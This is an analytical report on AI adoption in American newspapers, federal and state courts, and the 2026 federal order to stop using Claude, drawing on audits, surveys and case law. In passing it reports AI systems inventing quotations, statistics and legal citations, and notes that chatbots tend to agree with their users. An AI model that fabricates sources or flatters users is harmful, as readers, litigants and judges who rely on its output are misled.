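Newspapers have no equivalent of the White House budget office, so nobody can order the whole industry to adopt AI or to pause it. A paper that holds back may lose readers or money to papers that don't. Newspapers are a likely place to find the trap that caught the 100 invented newsrooms, if it exists anywhere. For the trap to exist there, refusing AI would have to leave a paper worse off than using it, and each paper's use would have to harm the others.

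### Nine percent of articles

The best measure of AI use in the American press comes from *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). Russell, Karpinska and colleagues took 186,507 articles that 1,528 US newspapers published online between mid-June and mid-September 2025 and ran each one through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether a person or an AI model wrote a text. Pangram labeled 5.2% of the articles AI-generated and 3.9% mixed, meaning that some passages looked AI-written and others human-written. Together that makes about 9%, but the share varied a lot.

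| Articles | Labeled AI-generated or mixed |
|---|---|
| Papers with circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% |
| Smaller papers | 9.3% |
| Weather stories | 27.7% |
| Science and technology stories | 16.1% |
| Health stories | 11.7% |
| Crime, law and justice stories | 5.2% |
| War and conflict stories | 4.3% |
| Opinion pages of three national papers | 4.56% |
| Other articles in the same three papers | 0.71% |

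The gap between large and small papers shrinks if every paper counts equally, however many articles it publishes. The average is then 5.0% for the very large papers and 8.5% for the rest. The circulation figures are also mostly from 2019 and cover only about half of the articles.

AI use varies even more by owner than by newspaper size. Pangram flagged more than 15% of articles at two chains, Boone Newsmedia and CherryRoad Media, but under 1% at Hearst and at Nash Holdings, which owns *The Washington Post*. At Advance Publications, the group that includes Cleveland.com, it flagged 81% of weather stories, months before Chris Quinn set up his AI rewrite desk. Advance discloses some of its AI use. PennLive, another of its sites, told readers under one weather story that AI had produced the first draft and that staff had edited it (Tobitt, 2025, *Study claims 9% of US newspaper articles at least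 partly AI generated*).

In the opinion pages of the three national papers, *The New York Times*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Washington Post*, the flagged share rose from 0.1% in 2022 to 3.4% in 2025. Most of the writers of flagged pieces were occasional guests, such as politicians, executives and scientists, while veteran columnists used almost no AI. A senator can decide alone to draft an op-ed with a chatbot, and the paper's editors may never learn of it.

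Readers usually don't learn of the AI use either. Russell and colleagues took 200 articles that Pangram had flagged, each from a different newspaper, and checked by hand whether they disclosed AI use. Seven did. Of the 200 newspapers, 186 had no public policy on AI, 12 allowed it under conditions and two banned it. Pangram had flagged an article from each of the two that banned it, though either flag could be a mistake. Russell and colleagues published the audit at a computational linguistics conference in July 2026. Its abstract gives the result of an earlier check, in which five of 100 articles disclosed AI use.

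### What a detector can't show

False alarms can't explain much of the 9%. Pangram reports that it wrongly flags 0.001% of human-written news articles, and independent researchers put the rate at 0.08%. Russell and colleagues also ran it on 5,029 opinion articles from before December 2022 (ChatGPT was released on November 30), and it flagged five of them, or 0.10%. At that rate, about 190 of the roughly 17,000 flagged articles in the whole sample would be false alarms. False alarms make up a larger share of flags where AI use is rare, and as many as one in seven flags in the news pages of the three national papers could be false.

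Missed cases are harder to estimate. Another detector, GPTZero, agreed with Pangram on 98.4% of the articles that Pangram labeled human-written, but on only 78.4% of those it labeled AI-generated. Russell and colleagues attribute the difference to how each program treats mixed text. They also found that Pangram tends to miss AI writing that has been machine-translated, so translation is less likely to explain why Pangram flagged 31% of articles in other languages, compared with 8% of those in English.

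Pangram has a stake in the result, because a finding that hidden AI writing is common helps sell its detector. Its co-founder Bradley Emi is one of the paper's eight authors, according to Maryland Today's *AI Use in Newspapers Is Widespread, Uneven and Rarely Disclosed*. The independent error rate and the check on old articles resolve most of the resulting concern about false alarms.

Neither helps establish who decided to use AI. At the Tacoma News Tribune, a reporter found that a colleague's feature had become choppy and no longer carried the colleague's byline. According to Phillips's *AI, meet CBA*, which draws on the Northwest Labor Press, the paper's owner, the McClatchy chain, had put the story through its Content Scaling Agent, a tool that runs on Anthropic's Claude. At another McClatchy paper, the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania, the company began putting journalists' bylines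 on stories that AI had produced, according to *AI fight explodes + Guild job opening* from the NewsGuild, the main union for American newspaper journalists. An audit would count all of these stories as AI use by the local newsroom, and in Pennsylvania it would attribute them to reporters who hadn't chosen to use AI.

Conversely, Pangram labeled one California article human-written even though it contained a quotation that AI had apparently written. The reporter probably received the quotation in that form from the person quoted, without knowing that AI was involved.

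### The pressure to adopt

American newspapers were losing staff long before they had chatbots. Pew Research Center counted about 71,000 newsroom employees at US newspapers in 2008 and about 31,000 in 2020. AI didn't cause that fall, but an editor with three reporters instead of seven has more reason to automate weather reports. Emi told Maryland Today that the gap between small and large papers may result from "collapsing news economies".

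Readers can also now get an answer without opening the article it came from. Pew tracked the browsing of about 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when it didn't. Searches that bring up a summary probably differ from other searches, so the summary may not account for the whole gap. A newspaper can't win those visits back by keeping AI out of its own newsroom, and losing them leaves it less money to pay people to do the work without AI. Pearce (2026), in *The fight that Hollywood and newsrooms have in common*, argues that media workers are bargaining with billion-dollar companies that trillion-dollar technology platforms are devouring.

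Some of the push to use AI comes from journalists. In a 2025 Thomson Reuters Foundation survey of more than 200 journalists in over 70 countries, mostly developing ones, more than half used AI to edit their work and about a third used it to generate text. Those respondents don't represent American newsrooms, but the pattern resembles the audit's finding that over 40% of the flagged articles were mixed.

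These pressures differ somewhat from the one in the model of the 100 newsrooms, where editors adopt AI because rival newsrooms are competing for the same readers. In the audit, local papers use the most AI, and many of them serve *news deserts*, places with little other credible reporting. A paper with no local rival can't be adopting AI to keep up with one. It does compete with everything else on its readers' phones, but a shrinking budget or an owner's savings target is a simpler explanation for its choice.

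The differences between owners also support this. Hearst publishes regional papers such as the Houston Chronicle as well as several small dailies, and they face the same loss of advertising and search traffic as other papers. Yet in the summer of 2025 Hearst produced nearly all its articles without detectable AI. If competition alone determined AI use, the share of articles with detectable AI would not range from under 1% to over 15% across chains in the same business. Hearst is a large and diversified company, so it may be able to afford a refusal that would put a family-owned weekly out of business. The audit is also more than a year old, and the tools have improved a great deal since. It shows that an outlet could refuse in 2025, at least if its owner was willing.

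### Whether one outlet's AI use costs the others

Readers say they dislike AI-written news. Russell and colleagues cite 2025 Pew surveys in which 56% of Americans said they would feel less confident about an article if they knew AI had written it, and 76% thought it important to know. In the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025*, only 19% were comfortable with AI-generated news and 30% with news produced by people and AI together. In experiments, readers find the same article less credible when it is labeled as machine-written.

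All of these figures concern an article, or a kind of article, that involves AI. They can't show whether AI use also lowers trust in newspapers that don't use it, which would be the shared harm in Schelling's sense. The argument that it does is an inference from the missing labels, and the audit provides enough numbers to work through it.

Russell and colleagues examined 100 articles that Pangram classified as AI-generated and 100 that it classified as human-written. They found at least one hallucinated claim, such as an invented quotation or a wrong statistic, in 41 of the first group and five of the second. If 5.2% of articles are AI-generated and these rates hold for both kinds, the chance that any given article contains such a claim is 0.052 × 0.41 + 0.948 × 0.05, or about 6.9%, for a reader who can't tell them apart. Without AI it would be 5%. A careful paper that never uses AI would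 come under the same extra suspicion, because readers can't tell that it is careful.

On those figures, the shared harm was small in 2025. If half of all articles were AI-generated and just as faulty, the chance would rise to 23%, and a reader would have good reason to doubt everything. The calculation probably overstates AI's own effect, since a paper that relies on AI is likely to have fewer editors and might print more errors anyway. It also assumes the reader has no other information. Someone who has taken the same paper for 20 years judges it by its record, which protects it from other papers' mistakes.

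There is more evidence for a second way that outlets can harm one another. If an AI label lowers trust in the article that carries it, an outlet that discloses its AI use loses trust that a secretive rival keeps. Each outlet then does better by staying quiet, which is consistent with the finding of seven disclosures in 200 articles.

A Fast Company opinion article (2025) takes the opposite view, arguing that most scandals over AI articles arose because a publication had passed them off as human work, as Sports Illustrated did with its fake writers. ESPN labels its AI write-ups of some games, and readers increasingly don't mind. The scandals can be consistent with the experiments, because an outlet that hides its AI use avoids a small loss on every article but runs a small risk of a very large one. As long as exposure is rare, hiding will look like the better choice to an individual publisher.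 A publisher that is caught bears the whole loss only if readers blame that outlet and not the press in general.

### Limits that held and limits that didn't

A newsroom's own policy is the easiest limit on AI to adopt or drop. Gannett, the largest US newspaper chain, was negotiating a contract with journalists at the Democrat & Chronicle in Rochester, New York. An early draft limited what AI could do. A later draft removed the limit and said that AI "may be used to generate news content", Digiday reports. The later draft also let the company change its ethics policy on AI "from time to time".

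*The New York Times* forbids using generative AI in its newsroom without human guidance and review. Its managers have been reluctant to write that policy into a union contract because they want flexibility as the technology changes, according to Columbia Journalism Review. A spokesman for the investigative newsroom ProPublica told a reporter, in an article carried by the Free Speech Center, that it would be a mistake "to freeze editorial decisions" in a contract that lasts for years. The argument has some merit, because a clause written for the tools of 2023 could easily ban something useful in 2026. But a policy that a publisher can revise at will does little to restrain the publisher when money gets tight, which is when the restraint would matter.

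Contracts have held up better, and the best test so far is at Politico. Its journalists' first union contract, from 2024, requires the company to give 60 days' notice of new AI tools that would materially change people's jobs or could lead to layoffs, bargain over them in good faith, and keep human oversight of any AI it uses in newsgathering. Politico then launched two tools without giving notice or bargaining. "Live Summaries" posted AI-written coverage of the 2024 Democratic convention and the vice-presidential debate on the homepage. Capitol AI Report-Builder let paying subscribers generate 500-word policy reports that cited reporters' work.

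The union filed grievances in August 2024, and in November 2025 an arbitrator ruled that the company had broken the contract. No editor had checked either tool's output. Politico left factual errors in the summaries uncorrected, and the reports contained "glaring errors", according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025). The arbitrator wrote that AI as Politico had used it "cannot yet rival the hallmarks of human output". After months of further talks, the company agreed to close the report tool and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. These details come from the union, which won the case. A trade press report, *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025), also attributes the arbitrator's findings to the union.

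The Politico case shows that one outlet can reverse a decision to use AI, and that a clause with a deadline and an arbitrator to enforce it can compel the outlet to do so. But the ruling took 15 months and was based on procedure, so Politico could still introduce another tool if it gave notice, bargained and had editors check the results.

Newer contracts directly limit how AI may be used. Journalists and other staff at The Philadelphia Inquirer ratified one by 156 votes to 4 in the fall of 2026. It bars realistic AI-generated images and video from editorial use, lets employees take their names off AI-generated content, and requires union members to help create or verify such content, according to Editor and Publisher's *Philadelphia Inquirer employees approve new contract with AI guardrails*. The Seattle Times has agreed that AI will not interview sources or write stories. Kaste's (2026)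 *Seattle Times journalists picket over AI* reports that the paper's union picketed in September anyway, because copy editors and photographers had no similar protection. So a paper may refuse AI for the work readers recognize as journalism and still use it to replace the people who check that work.

Reuters management rejected the union's proposal for human oversight of AI content, according to NewsGuild's *Unionized journalists at Reuters overwhelmingly authorize strike* (2026). Nearly 96% of the staff the union represents voted in November, and 94% of those voters backed a strike. Pay was at least as large a grievance as AI. The two sides later agreed on a tentative contract with new AI guardrails, but members still had to approve it, according to Roush's *Reuters union reaches tentative three-year deal* (2026).

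A contract binds only one employer, so a rival can still gain by using AI more freely. But when the same union bargains with many employers, it begins to resemble the league that Schelling's hockey player wanted. Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026) reports that the NewsGuild had AI provisions in 57 of its 283 US news contracts at one count, and in 85 to 90 by July 2026. If the total is still 283, that is less than a third. The clauses also vary in strength. After an eight-day strike, technology staff at *The New York Times* won one that sets up a committee to discuss AI, according to NewsGuild's *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI*.

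Most American journalists have no such clause. About one in six belonged to a union in 2022, and another 41% said they would join one if they could, according to a Pew survey that Columbia Journalism Review cites. Journalists can organize quickly in response to a company's use of AI. After McClatchy put its reporters' names on AI-produced stories, every journalist at the Centre Daily Times signed a union card within two weeks.

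### Evidence that would settle it

Changes of ownership could help distinguish the effects of competition from those of company policy, because a sale gives a paper a new owner but leaves it in the same town with the same rivals. Suppose a chain that uses a lot of AI buys 30 papers, and the share of their articles flagged for AI use rises from 3% to 12% within six months while neighboring papers stay near 4%. The new owner would be the obvious cause. If flagged shares instead rose sharply at papers that kept their owners, soon after a similar rise at their nearest rivals, competition would be the better explanation. Russell and colleagues have promised to keep adding new articles to their public dashboard, so researchers may soon be able to look for both patterns.

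An experiment could test whether one outlet's use of AI reduces trust in others. Researchers could tell a random half of the readers in a region that one local paper publishes AI-written stories, then ask all of them how much they trust a second paper that doesn't. If the informed readers trust the second paper less than the other readers do, the first paper's use of AI has hurt it. If they trust it more, refusing AI is a selling point, and an outlet that could prove its refusal to readers would have a commercial reason to keep refusing.

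## Courts: does one user's choice push the next?

Judges don't compete for readers as newspaper editors do, so they should find it easier to refuse AI. But they can't choose what people file. If litigants write with AI, every judge has to read the result, including the fifth of surveyed federal judges who ban AI in their own chambers.

Courts are therefore a good place to look for examples of one person's use of AI pushing others to use it. AI makes legal documents cheap to write, so people may file more and longer lawsuits. The number of judges hardly changes, so each would have more to read, and judges and their clerks may turn to AI to keep up. Someone in the court system had to choose earlier software, such as pretrial risk scores. With AI, the pressure to adopt would come from thousands of litigants who are only trying to win their own cases.

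The legal scholar Arbel (2025) fears that cheap AI tools will give people easier access to the courts but worse justice there, because the tools increase the "volume and verbosity" of what judges must handle. The evidence is good for the first steps of this argument but much weaker for the later ones.

### More people suing without a lawyer

Nan Zhong, an engineering manager at Google, contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organizations when he wanted to sue four universities that had rejected his son. He couldn't find a lawyer to take the case, so in early 2025 he and his son wrote the complaints with AI, according to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. They have since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits.

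Many others now sue without a lawyer, which American courts call filing *pro se*. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, examined about 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts since 2005, excluding cases brought by prisoners. For most of that time, at least one side had no lawyer in about 11% of cases. The share reached 16.8% in fiscal year 2025.

| Year | Cases with a self-represented side | Share of all cases | Sampled complaints with AI text |
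|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 average | 23,210 | about 11% | 0.1% (2019–2022) |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |
| Early 2026 | | | 18.0% |

The last column comes from a separate test. Shah and Levy drew 200 complaints (the document that opens a lawsuit) from each calendar year and ran them through Pangram, the detector that Russell and colleagues used on newspapers. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023 and 36 of the 200 from early 2026. The sample is small, so the true share for 2026 could be anywhere from about 13% to 24%. It also includes lawyers' complaints and underrepresents people without lawyers, because most contributors to its source archive are attorneys, journalists and researchers.

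Nearly all the growth in cases with an unrepresented party came from plaintiffs. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer rose from about 19,700 a year in 2015–2022 to about 39,200 in 2025, while cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell slightly.

Shah and Levy explain this with a model of a person deciding whether to sue. In an example with invented numbers, a man expects to win $2,000 from a credit bureau if he sues on his own, after paying the court's fee. Writing the documents would take him 50 hours, which he values at $50 each, or $2,500 in total, so he doesn't sue. A chatbot cuts the work to 10 hours, or $500, and he files. A woman with a larger claim expects to win $6,000 with a lawyer who charges $3,000, which leaves her $3,000. Alone she would expect to win $4,000 and spend $2,500 of her time, which leaves $1,500, so she hires the lawyer. With the chatbot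 she would clear $3,500 alone, so she files without the lawyer. The chatbot adds only the man's lawsuit to the court's work, because the woman would have sued anyway.

Shah and Levy's counts can't separate self-represented plaintiffs who would otherwise have hired a lawyer from those who would not have sued. But cases in which both sides had lawyers rose by about 7% over the earlier average instead of falling, so many of the self-represented plaintiffs are probably new to the courts.

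If the growth comes from AI making writing easier, it should show up in the kinds of case that mainly require a clear account of what happened. Shah and Levy split 86 types of case by how often people had gone without a lawyer before AI, which ranged from 51% in civil rights to 3% in patents. The self-represented share rose steeply in the types where it had been high and barely changed in the others. The growth was also nearly nationwide, with the 2025 count higher than in any year from 2005 to 2022 in all but six states. Vermont's rise was unusually large because a group of immigration litigants had chosen its court strategically.

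### Whether AI caused the rise

Shah and Levy don't claim to have shown that it did. Everyone with an internet connection got the chatbots at about the same time, so there is no comparison group without them. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that nobody has yet worked out whether AI is leading to lawsuits that would otherwise never have been filed.

Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* offers two other explanations, one of which is hardship. Household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and can't afford a lawyer. That would produce more self-represented defendants, but in federal court their number fell. Some debtors do sue their creditors, so hardship may still account for part of the rise. In *The New Pro Se* (2026), Or Cohen-Sasson of the University of Miami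 studies 2.8 million federal filings and finds that the surge doesn't correspond closely to the people who have the least money.

The other explanation is that federal agencies have stopped suing on people's behalf. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division has lost 70% of its attorneys. People often bring consumer and civil rights cases on their own, so this could well explain part of the jump in 2025, but not the jump the year before. The courts' 2024 fiscal year ended in September 2024, before the new administration took office, and by then the share had already risen from 11.4% to 14.5%.

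Self-representation before AI may also have been less steady than the 11% figure suggests. Georgetown Law reads Shah and Levy's data as showing a 42% rise in self-represented filings between 2008 and 2012, after the financial crisis. Law360 Pulse, using figures from the courts' administrative office, reports a rise of nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013. Either way, a recession led more people to represent themselves before chatbots were available. The current rise is larger, and AI probably caused a good part of it, but nobody yet knows how much.

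### What Stanford found in California

State and local courts handle over 90% of American civil litigation, but nobody had measured AI use in their filings until November 2026. Stanford researchers then found signs of AI-assisted writing in more than a third of the lawsuits filed in 2026 in Santa Clara and San Francisco counties (excluding debt collection), according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. In Santa Clara, the share among people without lawyers rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). Among complaints filed by lawyers, it was about a third.

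Detecting AI in legal writing is harder than in news, because lawyers use a narrow vocabulary and repeat stock passages. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that one detector flagged anywhere from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore collected nearly 1,000 filings in which judges had found fake citations, which made AI use almost certain. They then estimated how many complaints are closer to those filings than to filings from before ChatGPT. Complaints written with careful use of AI might resemble neither group, so the estimate is probably low.

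The true federal share may be higher than 18%. The Stanford researchers found that Pangram either missed AI in legal text or needed a lot of tuning. It also flagged only one old complaint out of 800 in the federal sample, so its mistakes there are more likely to be misses than false alarms.

None of this shows that AI has made state dockets longer, because a complaint with AI-generated text may come from someone who would have sued anyway. The National Center for State Courts reports that civil filings in state courts rose by 10.75% in 2023, the largest yearly increase since 2020, but were still below their pre-pandemic level. Contract cases led the increase, but they had risen even faster in 2022, by 21%, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year.

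### How a few more cases can slow everyone down

There are more self-represented cases, and the average one generates more paperwork. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, meaning the motions, replies, orders and scheduling notices in a case's court record. Before AI, the average self-represented case produced 16.9 entries in its first 180 days. By the second quarter of 2025, it produced 23.3. Because the number of these cases also grew, their total entries per court rose by 158%.

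Cases with lawyers on both sides also became busier, going from 18.2 entries to 22.5. Those lawyers weren't answering a self-represented opponent, so they were probably using AI themselves or replying to other lawyers who were. A motion usually obliges the other side to respond, and Shah and Levy suggest that this could lead to an arms race in which both sides write more without settling more. Their figures are consistent with an arms race, but also with each lawyer simply finding it easier to write.

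Extra work does much more harm in a nearly full court than in one with time to spare. The simplest model of a queue shows why. Suppose a court takes cases in order and can close 100 a month on average. Both the arrival of cases and the time each one takes vary at random. The average time from arrival to closing is then 1/(100 − arrivals) months, where "arrivals" is the average number of new cases a month.

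| Cases arriving per month | Average time to close | Cases open at once |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.6 days | 1 |
| 80 | 1.5 days | 4 |
| 90 | 3 days | 9 |
| 95 | 6 days | 19 |
| 99 | 30 days | 99 |

An increase from 90 to 95 arrivals a month adds less than 6% to the number of cases but doubles the average time, because it halves the court's spare capacity from ten cases a month to five. Longer filings can have the same effect. If 90 cases still arrive but thicker files reduce the number the court can close from 100 to 95 a month, the average time is again 1/(95 − 90) = 0.2 months, or six days.

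Most of the delay caused by a new lawsuit falls on other people. When a 91st person files, her own case takes about 0.11 months, but she also makes each of the other 90 litigants wait about 0.011 months longer, which adds up to about a month. She bears a tenth of the total delay and has no reason to consider the rest when she decides whether to sue.

Real cases last much longer than this, mostly because the parties need months to gather evidence and argue. The model covers only the time a case spends waiting for the judge. Real judges can also hurry, and they take urgent matters first.

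The federal data do not yet show the delay that the model predicts. Shah and Levy found that the share of self-represented cases that ended within 180 days stayed within its normal 2015 to 2019 range after 2022. Outcomes hardly changed either. Judges dismissed about 60% of the resolved cases before AI and 63% after, settlements rose from about 20% to 23%, and litigants without lawyers still won less than 1% of the time.

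The courts may have had enough spare capacity. Paperwork per case also didn't start to rise until 2025, so any delay may still be to come. A more worrying possibility is that judges keep up by giving each case less attention, which wouldn't show up in figures on time and outcomes. When the science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* faced a similar flood in February 2023, it closed to submissions for a while. Federal courts can't refuse cases wholesale, and only Congress can add judgeships, which it last did on a large scale in 1990.

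Quick dismissals could also hold the average time down. Cohen-Sasson found that judges dismissed 61.1% of complaints with signs of AI text, compared with 53.6% of the others, and that 47.8% of the AI group ended before the defendant answered, compared with 39%. Cohen-Sasson attributes this to AI removing two filters. Writing a complaint used to take so much effort that many people with weak cases gave up, and a lawyer might have told them they had no case, whereas a chatbot tends to agree with its user. That is plausible, but people with weak cases may also be the ones most likely to need a chatbot, so the comparison can't show that AI made any particular complaint worse.

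### Do busy judges turn to AI?

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results of the Northwestern survey, the best evidence on judges. About 62% of the 112 judges who replied had used AI in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used it weekly or daily. A third let their staff use it, including the 7.4% who encourage it.

The survey results don't show that workload drives AI use, because the questions on AI use, training and chambers policy don't cover how busy a judge is. Judges who use AI at home do tend to use it at work, with an association of 0.355 on a scale from 0 to 1, which Jaitley and colleagues call moderate. Some judges may have picked up the habit through private tasks such as planning vacations.

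Comparing types of judge is a rough way to check whether the influx of self-represented lawsuits is pushing judges toward AI. The lawsuits that Shah and Levy counted go to district judges and the magistrate judges who assist them, while bankruptcy judges hear other cases. If the influx were driving AI use, bankruptcy judges should use it least. Instead, 32.2% of bankruptcy judges use it weekly or daily, compared with 21.9% of magistrate judges and 13.9% of district judges. The groups are very small (31, 32 and 43 judges), and people without lawyers also appear in bankruptcy court, so this is only weak evidence against the idea.

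The judges' choice of tools suggests another explanation, that they took up AI where a company had put it in front of them. Westlaw, a legal database that judges and clerks already relied on, has added AI research features, and 38.4% of the judges have used them, compared with 28.6% for ChatGPT. One judge reads the Gemini answers that appear in ordinary Google searches. People who think suppliers decide the outcome would expect this pattern. What the judges use AI for also suggests that workload isn't the explanation. A judge with too much to read would presumably want help reading, but only 15.5% use AI to review documents, half as many as use it for legal research.

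A few judges said that they or their clerks use AI to spot briefs written by AI. This is one small sign that litigants' use of AI pushes judges to adopt it, though for a much narrower job than getting through the caseload.

Other answers show judges resisting AI or learning from one another. One judge who discourages AI had not found chambers "at a great disadvantage for failing to utilize" it. Another let law clerks try an AI research assistant, decided with them that the risks outweighed the benefits, and banned it for casework. A third gives defenders of scattered adoption a strong example by forbidding generative AI until other federal judges have finished testing it, on the principle that it is good to learn "by other people's mistakes".

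The pressure is probably greater on state judges, whom the survey didn't cover. *U.S. Courts Navigate Internal AI Adoption as Caseloads Surge* (Saxena, 2026) reports on a Stanford conference in April 2026 where panelists described judges with more than 100 cases on some mornings and said three quarters of litigants had no lawyer. Saxena also reports that state judges are trying AI tools to manage their dockets. This comes closest to supporting the last part of the chain, but it rests on panelists' accounts, and nobody has counted how many state judges do this or studied why.

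An overloaded court could have good reason to use AI. Debt collectors often win by default because the person they sue never responds, and the court is supposed to check the papers first. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, audited 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. In 4% the papers had defects that should have prevented any judgment, and in another 10% the debtor should have owed less. People who checked the papers with an AI assistant made up to 62% fewer errors and worked up to 34% faster. The gains were largest for rules that required a lot of searching through documents.

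In the queue model, a court that used AI to close up to 110 cases a month instead of 100 could take in 95 a month and close each in two days on average, faster than when it took in 90 without AI. So if judges do respond to the load by adopting AI, their adoption could relieve the pressure that caused it. Shah and Levy suggest letting federal judges use AI more freely, or building a new lower court that sorts the simplest cases mostly with AI. But a faster court might attract more lawsuits.

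### Rules for one courtroom at a time

Most of the rules so far come from individual judges, whose standing orders apply to anyone filing in their cases. There are enough orders that the law firm Ropes & Gray keeps a tracker, *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI*, searchable by court and judge. In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, the Stanford policy fellow Pfefferkorn notes that invented citations keep appearing despite the orders, formal ethics opinions and training courses.

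Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about false citations. At one count it had 712 from around the world, about 90% of them written in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*. By April 2026, Saxena was reporting at least 1,000 incidents. These counts cover only the fakes that judges caught and wrote about, so they also rise when judges look harder. Each one took up a judge's time, so false citations add to the courts' workload even when judges catch them.

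*Who Checks the Citations?* (2026) finds that courts have moved to harsher sanctions because lighter ones did not deter people, but calls the sanctions "reactive and unevenly applied". In Los Angeles, a judge fined a lawyer for the insurer State Farm $999.99 over motions that cited nonexistent cases. A fine of $1,000 would have required a notice to the State Bar of California, according to Law360's *State Farm Attorney Sanctioned $999.99 For AI Hallucinations*. Prosecutors have made such mistakes too. A California appeals court has appointed a judge to find out how AI errors got into four criminal cases in Nevada County, according to Johnson's *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases* (2026).

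Sanctions work best on lawyers, who have a license and a reputation to protect. People who represent themselves have neither, often don't know that AI can invent a case, and can't look one up in the commercial databases that lawyers pay for. Their filings have also grown the most.

A uniform federal rule looks unlikely for now. In November 2026, Law360 attributed the delay to worries about burdening litigators, the slow pace of rule-making and the difficulty of defining AI. Ontario is further along. Its Civil Rules Committee has drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and planned to publish them in November (Wilbur, 2026, *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence*). The Illinois Supreme Court (2026) has set up a permanent 18-member committee to study AI in its courts, including safeguards, training and oversight.

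These measures deal with false citations, evidence, or what courts do themselves, and none of them limits how much people file. That may be the right choice, since Americans have had a statutory right to represent themselves in federal court since 1789, and a limit would also stop people like the Zhongs. But if the volume of filings pushes judges toward AI, the present rules don't address that cause.

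### Courts with different loads

Researchers could test whether heavier caseloads push judges to use AI, because self-represented cases didn't increase everywhere. In 14 of the 94 federal districts, the number of these cases in 2025 was below its peak from before AI. Jaitley and colleagues could repeat their survey and record each judge's caseload. If weekly use had risen from 22% to 45% in the districts where these cases doubled, but only to 25% in the 14 where they fell, workload would be the likely reason. If use had reached about 40% in both groups, habit or the suppliers would be a better explanation.

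A similar test could measure AI's effect on a court's speed. One judge in the survey wrote that only certain judges and districts had access to approved AI tools, under a pilot program. If the courts' administrators chose the next districts at random, researchers could compare how long motions wait for a ruling in districts with and without the tools. Motions would be a better measure than whole cases because most of the time a motion is pending, it is with the judge.

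Now that almost everyone can use a chatbot, it is harder to find out whether AI leads people to file lawsuits they would not otherwise have filed. Courts' self-help centers could offer a good drafting tool to a random half of the people who ask for help, then count how many in each half go on to sue. The experiment would understate the effect because the other half could still use ChatGPT at home, but a clear difference between the halves would answer the question that Tashea says nobody has answered.

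## Can adoption be undone? The 2026 order to drop Claude

A bad total outcome is much less worrying if adopters can back out of it. One judge in the Northwestern survey banned an AI research assistant after the law clerks had tried it, but that was a single office leaving a tool it had barely started using. The US government attempted a much larger withdrawal on February 27, 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, including Claude.

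Anthropic would let the Pentagon use Claude for anything except mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon wanted to use it for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, Trump announced the ban in a social media post. Most agencies had to stop using Claude immediately, while the Pentagon got six months because its military platforms already relied on it (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026, *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label officials normally reserve for foreign adversaries.

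Even this blunt order left agencies some discretion. By April the government had not issued government-wide instructions for carrying it out, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The Office of Personnel Management, which runs the civil service, stopped using Claude soon after the announcement. NASA said it would meet a six-month deadline.

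### What agencies had built, and what replaced it

On the day of the order, GSA removed Anthropic from its shared AI platform and the schedule agencies buy from. Finding out who was using Claude was harder. FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* reviewed the 2025 inventories of 20 agencies and found Claude or Anthropic in roughly half. That is probably an undercount, since the Treasury didn't list Claude even though about 100 of its engineers were writing code with it.

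| Agency | What staff used Claude for | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury | Writing software | Moved to OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini, and began testing xAI's Grok |
| State Department | A chatbot that thousands of staff use to summarize, draft and translate | Removed Claude from the chatbot, which could run on several models |
| Health and Human Services (HHS) | A general chatbot, open to the whole workforce since December 2025 | Shut off access |
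| OPM | Summaries, drafts and decision support, still in testing | Stopped |
| International Trade Administration | Automating research reports | Stopped |
| NASA | A pilot chatbot at one center and a planned one at another | Began reviewing its systems |

The Treasury told FedScoop that its move away from Claude had gone easily, and OPM said it had hardly begun using Claude. The Decoder's *Federal AI shakeup* reports that the State Department replaced Claude with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was already an old model. Fierce Biotech's *HHS bans Claude AI tool* reports that HHS kept AI available, telling employees to move their work to the department's other approved AI tools.

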